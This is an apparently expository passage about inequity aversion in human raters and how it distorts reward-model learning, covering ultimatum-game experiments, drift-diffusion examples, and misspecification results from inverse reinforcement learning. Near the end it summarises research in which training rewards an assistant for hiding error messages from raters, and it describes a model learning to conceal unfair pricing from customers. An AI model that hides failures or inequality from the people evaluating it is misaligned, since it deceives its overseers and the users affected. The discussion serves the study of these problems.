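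Participants rejected offers from human and AI proposers equally often, whereas most of the earlier studies that Treiman and colleagues cite found that people accept more unfair offers from a machine. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their participants may have reacted less strongly to the human partner because they played online and saw only an anonymous silhouette. Later results also differ. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports that people played in a more economically rational way when they thought their opponent was an AI. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), the lowest offer people would accept was 4.17 from an AI and 4.12 from a human, a difference of about 3% of a standard deviation. The effect of facing an AI is separate from the effect of training one, because people in the training groups were told that the AI would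 learn from their answers to human proposers too.

### Five more experiments and a second session

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from their university, WashU. Some participants learned that their choices would train an AI proposer, and others did not. Those training the AI changed their choices in ways that would teach it to make fair offers, whether or not they could benefit directly. TRIADS, the WashU institute that funded the research, also describes much the same results in a version where participants learned that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

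The researchers then invited people to play again and told them that their responses would not train an AI. People who had trained one in the first session kept their changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that it had become a habit. Participants may instead have decided in the first session which offers they would take and wanted to be consistent. Either way, telling people that the training is over does not restore the choices they would have made if they had never trained an AI.

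### Training an AI that receives offers

When people train a proposer they will meet later, fairness and self-interest both favour refusing low offers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, put the two in conflict by having participants train a responder instead. In three experiments, participants decided whether to accept sums of money. Some learned they were training an AI to respond to proposals that they or other participants would make in a follow-up session, while others were told nothing about training.

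A participant who will make offers to this AI gains by teaching it to accept low offers. If it accepts \$1 out of \$10, the participant can keep \$9, compared with at most \$6 if it refuses anything below \$4. Accepting low offers also earns the participant more money in the first session. Participants who were training the AI still refused unfair offers, even though self-interest favoured accepting them in both sessions.

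Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition when they train AI. They infer it from the refusals themselves, treating refusal as intuitive and acceptance as deliberate. But people can also refuse after careful thought, for example because they do not want an AI to tolerate unfair treatment, so the choice alone is not enough to tell how a participant reached it.

Response time would not easily show why someone refused an unfair offer, because a fast refusal can come from either strong dislike of the offer or a lack of care. Varying time pressure would be a more direct test. If refusal is intuitive, people who must answer within a few seconds should refuse more unfair offers than people who must wait before answering.

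### Learning to mind inequality

The fairness preferences that people bring to training can also change through contact with others. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning*, which covered both disadvantageous inequality (having less than the other person) and advantageous inequality (having more). When the gap is the same size, responders refuse offers far more often if they would get less than if they would get more.

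The first experiment had 200 participants and three stages:

1. Participants responded for themselves to splits of a dollar, from 90 cents for the proposer and 10 for them to the reverse.
2. They responded on behalf of another person, called the Teacher, and learned after each decision what the Teacher would have preferred. The researchers had set the Teacher's preferences in advance. For half the participants, the Teacher mostly refused splits that gave the Teacher less. For the others, the Teacher mostly refused unequal splits in either direction.
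3. They responded for themselves again.

The table shows how participants' own refusal rates changed between the first and last stages, in percentage points.

| Split (proposer : responder) | Teacher minded having less | Teacher minded having less or more |
|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | +18 | +14 |
| 70 : 30 | +14 | +12 |
| 50 : 50 | No clear change | No clear change |
| 30 : 70 | No clear change | +9 |
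| 10 : 90 | No clear change | +12 |

Participants refused more offers of the kinds that their Teacher disliked, even when refusing meant giving up the larger share. Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not easily explain refusals of the larger share. A responder would need a beta above 1.125 to refuse 90 cents because the proposer would get only 10, and above 1.75 to refuse 70 cents. Both values exceed Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1. The participants may instead have learned a rule that one ought to refuse unequal splits.

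In the second experiment, the Teacher gave no feedback on the two most extreme splits, so participants had to work out from the moderate ones what the Teacher would want. They still refused the 90:10 split more often afterwards, by 13 to 18 points. Refusals of the 10:90 split rose by 6 points among participants whose Teacher minded having more, which could be chance, and fell by 6 among the others. The 12-point gap between the groups is stronger evidence that participants had generalised.

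Zhang and colleagues also compared statistical models of how participants learned during the second stage. The best-fitting model assumed that participants were estimating the Teacher's envy and guilt, which correspond to alpha and beta. It fitted better than models in which they learned the right answer to each split separately. A later version of the study, *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, compares the two groups directly. As the second stage went on, participants whose Teacher disliked splits in the responder's favour increased their refusals of those splits more than the other group did.

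### Rival explanations

The simplest reading of the training experiments is that people want AI to be fair and will pay a little to teach it. Self-interest could explain the first experiment of 2023 equally well, because the follow-up session would pay participants 15% of one round's earnings. An AI that offered a dollar more in that round would bring the participant an extra 15 cents, three times the expected cost of refusing every unfair offer in the first session. But self-interest does not explain the results when only other people will meet the AI, and it predicts the wrong choices when participants train a responder for their own later proposals.

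Self-interest may still contribute. In their second 2023 experiment, Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between people who would meet the AI and people who would not, but with groups of that size they could have missed a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

People might also train a fair AI for others in the hope that others will do the same for them. Treiman and colleagues raise this possibility and propose testing it with a single session, so that nobody can return the favour. The version that TRIADS describes comes close to such a test. If no participant will meet the AI, neither reciprocity nor concern for other participants can explain the refusals. They would instead have to come from participants caring how the AI behaves outside the study or valuing its fairness for its own sake.

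Social norms could explain the extra refusals regardless of what happens to the AI, because people who know their choices are being recorded may do what they think a decent person should do. In the 2023 experiments, everyone in a training group saw a webcam in every round, and no group saw the webcam without the message about training. Feeling watched could therefore have produced all of the extra refusals, and would explain why they were about as common whoever was going to meet the AI. Showing the webcam with a message that the researchers were recording the choices for their own use would separate the effect of being observed from the effect of training the AI.

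WashU reports a similar caution from Kool, one of the researchers, who says participants may not have considered future consequences at all. The experiment might simply have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers did not ask participants about their motives or strategies.

Experimenter demand is harder to exclude. Participants read in every round that an AI was learning from them, so they may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would teach it something good, and doing so cost them only a few cents. Two features of the design count against this explanation. Each participant saw only one version of the instructions, so they could not tell which comparison the researchers planned to make. Participants also saw in every round whether the proposer was a human or an AI, which could have suggested that they were expected to treat the two differently,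 but they did not. Demand could also explain the results of the learning experiments, because participants who had just spent a stage matching a Teacher's preferences might have thought they were meant to continue.

In the second session of the 2024 experiments, participants were told that no AI was learning from them. Habit or a social norm could explain why they kept refusing, but a wish to teach the AI, of any kind, could not, unless they disbelieved the researchers. The evidence that people choose differently when training AI is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why.

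A dictator game could narrow the possibilities. One person divides the money and the other cannot refuse, so a generous split cannot be a punishment or an attempt to avoid refusal. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2021) used a sequence of dictator games in which participants' choices trained an algorithm. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to dictator games.

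### From money games to comparing text

Paid raters usually know that their choices will train a model, so they resemble the training groups in these experiments. A developer has no control group, however, and so can't tell what the same raters would choose if they were not training a model. Some of the experiments' participants also come from the same labour market as paid raters. Treiman and colleagues recruited on Prolific, as did Liu, Cai and colleagues for their test of golden questions.

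A responder gives up money to refuse an unfair offer, while a rater who marks down an unfair response normally loses nothing. The 2023 experiments involved very little money, so they resemble rating more closely than a large negotiation would. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake. By the same reasoning, raters might act less on their sense of fairness if a bonus depended on agreeing with expert labels that ignored fairness.

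Most comparisons of text also don't involve an unfair split that a rater could reject. Neither answer about the blue sky treats anyone unequally, so a wish to teach fairness should not affect that choice. That wish could affect a choice between two pieces of advice on dividing an inheritance, or between two descriptions of an ethnic group. In these cases the inequality is between strangers, whereas the responder in an ultimatum game is one of the two people affected, so a higher refusal rate in the game does not show how strongly a rater would object to unfairness between other people.

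People might also change other kinds of choices when they know that an AI is learning from them. For example, a rater might choose a cautious answer for training but prefer to read a blunt one. The ultimatum game cannot test this, because its offers differ only in how they divide the money. The direction of any change would depend on what each rater wants AI to be like. Treiman points out in the WashU release that other people might have different agendas from her participants.

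Raters also work under written guidelines, while Treiman and colleagues let participants decide for themselves what to teach. Clear guidelines could reduce the influence of a rater's own sense of fairness or replace it with the developer's. The study by Zhang and colleagues suggests that feedback could also have a lasting effect. A reviewer who tells raters after each comparison which response the developer would have preferred plays much the same role as the Teacher, and the raters might then carry the developer's standard into their own choices. Habits also have more time to form, because raters do this work for weeks or months, whereas the 2023 sessions lasted about six minutes.

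In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign raters to two groups and give both the same pay, interface and pairs of responses. They would tell one group that its choices will train a language model, and the other that its choices are for a survey of readers. Some pairs would differ in how fairly they treat someone, and others only in clarity or detail. If being told about training changed raters' choices only on the fairness pairs, that would be evidence that they specifically want to teach the model fairness. If it changed their choices on both kinds of pairs, that would mean they apply a different standard whenever they train a model. A second session, in which both groups believe they are answering a survey, would show whether the change lasts.

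## How inequity aversion misleads a model that uses extra signals

The contract results don't carry over to a developer who only infers preferences, but inequity aversion can still mislead the reward model. If none of the model's inputs represents inequality, the model will attribute a rater's dislike of inequality to something else. An accurate signal of preference strength can make this error larger.

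### Four offers to one rater

Suppose a rater plays the responder in the ultimatum game and receives offers of \$1, \$3, \$4 and \$5 out of \$10. The rater follows Fehr and Schmidt's formula with $\alpha = 1$, so falling a dollar behind costs as much as a dollar of income is worth. An offer of $s$ leaves the rater $10-2s$ behind and refusing has a utility of zero, so the utility difference between accepting and refusing is

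$$v = s - (10-2s) = 3s - 10.$$

The table gives the mean response times from the drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1. The last column gives the times a developer would expect if the rater cared only about their own money.

| Offer | Dollars behind | Utility difference | Usual choice | Mean response time | Time expected from own money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1 | 8 | −7 | Refuse | 0.14 | 0.76 |
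| \$3 | 4 | −1 | Refuse | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| \$4 | 2 | 2 | Accept | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| \$5 | 0 | 5 | Accept | 0.20 | 0.20 |

People decide fastest on the \$1 offer, although a model based only on their own money predicts that this decision will be the slowest because so little is at stake.

Suppose the developer recovers all four utility differences correctly from the choices and times, then tries to explain them as a multiple of the rater's own money. The least-squares slope is

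$$\frac{1(-7)+3(-1)+4(2)+5(5)}{1^2+3^2+4^2+5^2} = \frac{23}{51} \approx 0.45.$$

A positive slope predicts that the rater will accept each offer more often than not, including the two they usually refuse. Fitting the same model to unlimited choices without response times gives a slope of about 0.12, so the model predicts that the rater accepts a \$1 offer 56% of the time. Adding response times raises this to 71%. The rater would actually accept fewer than one such offer in a million.

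The prediction gets worse because the strong acceptance of \$5 raises the slope by more than the strong refusal of \$1 lowers it. The refusal then accounts for 81% of the remaining squared error, which no slope can remove. If the developer adds the number of dollars behind as a second input, the fit is exact, with a weight of 1 on own money and −1 on each dollar behind. Response times then help separate strong refusals from weaker ones, since the mean time is 0.14 for a utility difference of −7 and 0.25 for a difference of −4.

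A reward model for text has many more inputs than the rater's own money, so a false explanation may fit its data well. Suppose the \$1 offer was also the only one with curt wording, and the model can detect curtness but not inequality. The best fit values a dollar at 0.6 and curtness at −7.6. The model would then predict a utility difference of −4.6 for a curt offer of an equal split, which the rater would readily accept. Methods that rank or weight comparisons by speed have the same weakness. They would treat the refusal of \$1 as the strongest of the four preferences, and the own-money model gets that one most wrong.

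### Response times in real money games

Numano, Frith and Haruno (2026), in *The human dorsal anterior cingulate facilitates acceptance of unfair offers*, scanned the brains of 63 people as they played the responder, with ten seconds for each decision. Participants refused 73.5% of offers that gave them a tenth of the total, and on the most unequal offers they refused faster than they accepted. Of the drift-diffusion models compared, the best included the participant's own payoff, how far they were behind the other person, and how far they were ahead. The two people's payoffs alone could not account for the choices and response times. Participants who gave more weight to being behind refused more often and more quickly.

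However, the average response times don't follow the order in the four-offer example. Participants took an average of 2.56 seconds over offers that left them behind and 1.91 seconds over the other offers. Differences between people could explain part of this. A rater with $\alpha = 0.125$ is indifferent to an offer of \$1, so they would take the longest over an offer that a rater with $\alpha = 1$ refuses at once. A developer who pooled the two raters' times could conclude that people have only mild feelings about very unequal offers.

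*Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) shows how informative response times can be when the model contains the right term. Thirty people in Zurich each made 120 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. The 72 choices in which the participant was ahead under both options measure beta, and the 48 in which they were behind measure alpha. Konovalov and Krajbich put Fehr and Schmidt's formula into the drift and estimated each person's parameters from response times alone. Ranking participants by these estimates agreed significantly with ranking them by estimates from their choices. *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* uses a similar method to estimate each person's ideal division of points.

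Without such a model, response times are easy to misread. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* describes 25 people who chose between a selfish and a generous division. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. The cost of generosity varied between choices, so these times also depended on how attractive each trade-off was, and the difference does not by itself show that selfishness is intuitive.

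People may also lean towards one kind of choice before they consider the amounts. *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* fits separate drift-diffusion models to people with selfish and generous predispositions. If the tally of evidence starts at $z_0$ instead of zero, the ratio that recovers preference strength becomes

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{v}{b} + \frac{z_0}{b\,\mathbb{E}[T]}.$$

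With $b = 1$ and $z_0 = 0.3$, a person with no preference between two divisions would appear to have a utility difference of 0.33. This error would average out across raters if their starting points varied randomly around zero, but not if most of them shared a lean towards fairness.

### Confidence, agreement and metadata

Stated confidence fails in the same way as response time. A rater who correctly estimates how likely they are to repeat each choice would say 88% for the \$3 offer, 98% for the \$4 offer and almost 100% for the other two. The own-money model predicts the least confidence on the \$1 offer. A developer who turns confidence into a margin or a weight would therefore train the model strongly to fit the refusal of \$1 using whatever inputs it has. Honest, well-calibrated reports don't prevent this, because confidence in a choice doesn't indicate the reason for it.

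Agreement between raters can also mislead the model, because raters can share an aversion to inequality. Suppose four raters have alphas of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 4. A rater refuses \$1 if their alpha is above 0.125 and \$3 if it is above 0.75. All four refuse \$1 and accept \$5, so both decisions look equally clear. They split evenly on \$3, which a soft label of 0.5 would record as indifference, even though the utility difference between accepting and refusing ranges from 2.2 for the lowest alpha to −13 for the highest.

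A developer who uses rater metadata can mistake a fair-minded rater for a careless one. Suppose the developer assumes that everyone values a dollar equally and estimates a reliability factor for each rater from their choices. A rater who cares only about money gets a factor of 1, while the rater with $\alpha = 1$ gets 0.12, although both are equally careful. If the developer then weights labels by reliability, the second rater's choices have almost no effect on training, and most of the evidence about fairness is lost.

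Group labels produce a different error. If one group has an alpha of 0 and another an alpha of 1, and the developer fits a separate own-money model to each group's utility differences, the slopes would be 1 and 0.45. The developer would conclude that the second group cares less than half as much about money, when the groups differ only in how much they dislike being behind. Metadata that records the payoffs helps more, because the model can then estimate a separate alpha for each group or rater.

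### How wrong the model of the rater can be

Researchers have studied the general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person wants from their actions and usually assumes that people choose better actions more often.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in this assumption can, in the worst case, lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset with continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed behaviour, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived, because the person deviates from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset.

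Their second result is more encouraging. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$, which roughly means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone switch to vanilla. If $c$ measures the strength of that concavity, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big],$$

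where $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the inferred and true parameters, and the right side averages the divergence between the person's actual behaviour $\pi^*$ and the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$. Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers moved their model of the player from near-perfect play towards the way people really played, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

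The bound provides limited reassurance about inequity aversion. With $\alpha = 1$, the own-money model predicts that the rater will accept \$1 88% of the time, so the divergence on very unequal offers is large. If only 2% of a developer's comparisons involve unequal treatment and the model is right about the rest, the average divergence may be small, but the error could fall mostly on the comparisons where fairness matters. The bound also assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true reward. If fairness is part of what the rater wants, a reward model that cannot represent inequality has no such setting.

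Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between rewards, because two rewards can be close and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. They also object that real data rarely determine a single best-fitting reward, and that nobody has shown when the concavity condition holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the first two limits and give a simple navigation task in which the concavity condition fails.

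Skalse and Abate prove that the standard models of noisy choice guarantee nothing about the inferred reward when observed behaviour changes, even by an arbitrarily small amount. They compare rewards by how they rank courses of action. Intuitively, if a rater has a 51% chance of choosing A but the developer records 49%, the data have hardly changed but the inferred preference has reversed.

Skalse and Abate's earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) identifies exactly which errors each standard model tolerates. Misjudging how random a person's choices are does not change the inferred ranking, but a slightly wrong discount rate, or a slightly wrong account of what each action leads to, can change it almost completely. Comparing two short texts involves neither, so these two results apply more directly to raters who judge an AI system's work over many steps.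 Skalse and Abate add that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the failures, as long as the true reward is still allowed.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that treating a short-sighted person as merely noisy made inference much worse, while a model with the right kind of bias often did much better, even when the size of the bias was wrong. Similarly, for the four offers, setting $\alpha$ too low or too high is still better than leaving inequality out. With $\alpha$ set to 0.5 instead of 1, the model correctly predicts the refusal of \$1 and errs only on \$3. With $\alpha$ set to 2, it gets \$1, \$3 and \$5 right and is indifferent to \$4.

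*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) supports the same lesson with real preferences. Raters compared short stretches of behaviour. A model that assumed they judged how far each stretch fell short of the best possible decisions predicted their choices better than one that assumed they added up its rewards. The first model also led to policies that suited people better.

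### Visible and hidden inequality

Some inequality is visible in the text that both the rater and the reward model receive, as when a response advises a parent to leave the house to one child and nothing to the other. The model may still learn the wrong rule, such as penalizing the word "inheritance", but varied examples can correct this.

Other inequality doesn't appear in the text. A rater who sees a detailed answer to one customer's question doesn't know whether other customers got a worse one. Suppose the rater would value the detailed answer at 3 if everyone received one and at −1 if only some did, and thinks the two cases equally likely. Their expected value is 1. A second rater, who doesn't care what others receive, values the answer at 1 in either case. The two raters make the same choices at the same speed and with the same confidence, so no signal of preference strength can distinguish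 them. The first rater couldn't see whether other customers got a worse answer, so any actual inequality never affected their judgement.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. It studies raters who see only part of what an AI system did and fill in the rest from their beliefs. In one example, an assistant installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only the log. If the rater is too trusting, training rewards the assistant for hiding failures, but if the rater is too suspicious of a silent log, training can reward the assistant for producing a needlessly long log.

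Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of what raters believe, a developer may be unable to work out what they want. Two outcomes that look the same to the rater can have different values, and the developer can learn only their average from the comparisons. Lang and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that took the rater's beliefs into account in four simulated cases. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for beliefs found it in three cases, though the researchers attribute one of these to luck. Lang and colleagues also prove that when comparisons do determine the reward, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the result.

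If raters penalize only the inequality they can see, a model could similarly learn to conceal it. Suppose raters mark down a response that tells a customer others paid less, but don't mark down one that omits this. A language model trained on their choices would learn to leave it out, and customers would still pay different prices.

A rater's own pay poses the opposite problem, because the rater knows it but it isn't in the reward model's data. General resentment over pay lowers the value of both responses equally, so it cancels out when the rater compares them. It can still affect the data if one response concerns wages or wealth, or if an underpaid rater takes less care. Suppose resentment lowers a rater's boundary from 1 to 0.5 while their utility difference stays at 1. They now pick the better response 73% of the time instead of 88%, and their mean response time falls from 0.76 to 0.23.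 A developer who still assumes a boundary of 1 would infer a utility difference of 4.3 from the faster responses. Response times change when pay changes, but the developer can't tell from them that pay is the cause.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to show raters both sides of a possible inequality and give the reward model the same information. For money, this means both people's payoffs. For a chatbot, a developer could show raters the answers that two users received to the same question and ask about the pair. This costs more because raters have more to read, and it may draw their attention to differences they would otherwise ignore. As a compromise, Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones based on less.

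Guessing the missing information is riskier. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a learner that has to estimate the unseen part of a situation. Errors in that estimate add to the error in the learned reward, on top of the usual error from limited data. Collecting more comparisons would not correct a developer's wrong guess about how the system treated other users.

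A developer can also ask for an impartial judgement separately. The rater would first say which response is more useful to the person who asked, and then whether either response treats anyone unfairly. If the two answers conflict, fairness may have influenced the rater's overall choice, which a single question would not reveal. Raters may still fail to set their own position aside, so the developer could check by randomly varying a bonus unrelated to the responses. If the answers change with the bonus, they are not impartial.

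Feedback on these questions needs care because correcting raters on a few of them could change their answers to many others, as the Teacher's feedback did in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

Recording whom raters compare themselves with is just as important as recording payoffs. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) gives Fehr and Schmidt's formula for $N$ people:

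$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max\{x_j-x_i,0\} - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\max\{x_i-x_j,0\}.$$

Suppose a rater earns \$10, one colleague earns \$18 and three others earn \$10. The rater is \$2 behind on average if they compare themselves with all four colleagues, but \$8 behind if they think only of the best-paid one. A utility loss of 2 means an alpha of 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so a developer who assumes the wrong group gets alpha wrong by a factor of four. Briefly asking raters whom they had in mind would reduce the guesswork, although they may not know.

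Finally, the developer can test the finished model on allocation pairs, which are choices between divisions of money with known payoffs. The four offers would be a poor test by themselves. They all divide \$10, so the number of dollars behind is always $10-2s$, and a model with own money and a constant fits them perfectly with the formula $3s-10$. It would appear to understand inequality without representing it. Changing the total exposes the error:

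| New offer | Rater's utility difference | Own money alone | Own money and a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$3 out of \$6 | 3 | 1.35 | −1 |
| \$4 out of \$20 | −8 | 1.80 | 2 |

The model with a constant rejects an equal split but accepts a fifth of the total. A good set of pairs would also include divisions that put the rater ahead, as Konovalov and Krajbich's experiment did. The developer should not assume that raters dislike being ahead. Participants in *Inequality signals in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex inform social preference models* tried to get ahead, and a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula that allowed for this explained their behaviour better than the original.

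Passing such a test shows that a model can represent inequality between payoffs, but not that it will recognise unfairness in ordinary text, where nobody states the amounts. To test that, the developer would need pairs of responses that differ only in how they treat someone.

### Whether to correct for fairness or learn it

The case for learning a fairness preference is that people often want AI systems to be fair. The participants who gave up money when training an AI wanted it to make fair offers, or at least behaved as if they did. A developer who treated their refusals as errors would train a system that divides money less fairly than the participants intended. Correcting the preference also gives the developer a great deal of power, because the developer could label any disliked preference a bias.

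The argument for correcting for inequity aversion is that some of it depends on the rater's circumstances and has nothing to do with the response. A user asking for help with a contract has no reason to want an answer shaped by a rater's resentment of colleagues' bonuses. Dislike of having less than others can also be destructive, since a rater with a high alpha would pay to leave a richer person worse off. Few people would want an AI system to generally make that trade-off.

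It therefore makes sense to learn raters' preferences about how a response treats people, and to correct for preferences about their own pay or status. One test is whether someone in a different position would make the same judgement. This test is hardest to apply when a response disadvantages the rater's own group. The rater may object out of self-interest, but may also notice a harm that outsiders miss. It would be a mistake to discard their judgement as partial or to treat it as representative of everyone. The developer should collect judgements from people inside and outside the group, and keep the two sets separate until someone has decided how to combine them.

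Either way, the developer has to include inequality in the model during training. In the four-offer example, a developer who wants only the value of money should fit one term for money and one for being behind, then drop the second, which leaves the correct value of 1 per dollar. If they omit inequality from the start, they get 0.45 per dollar.
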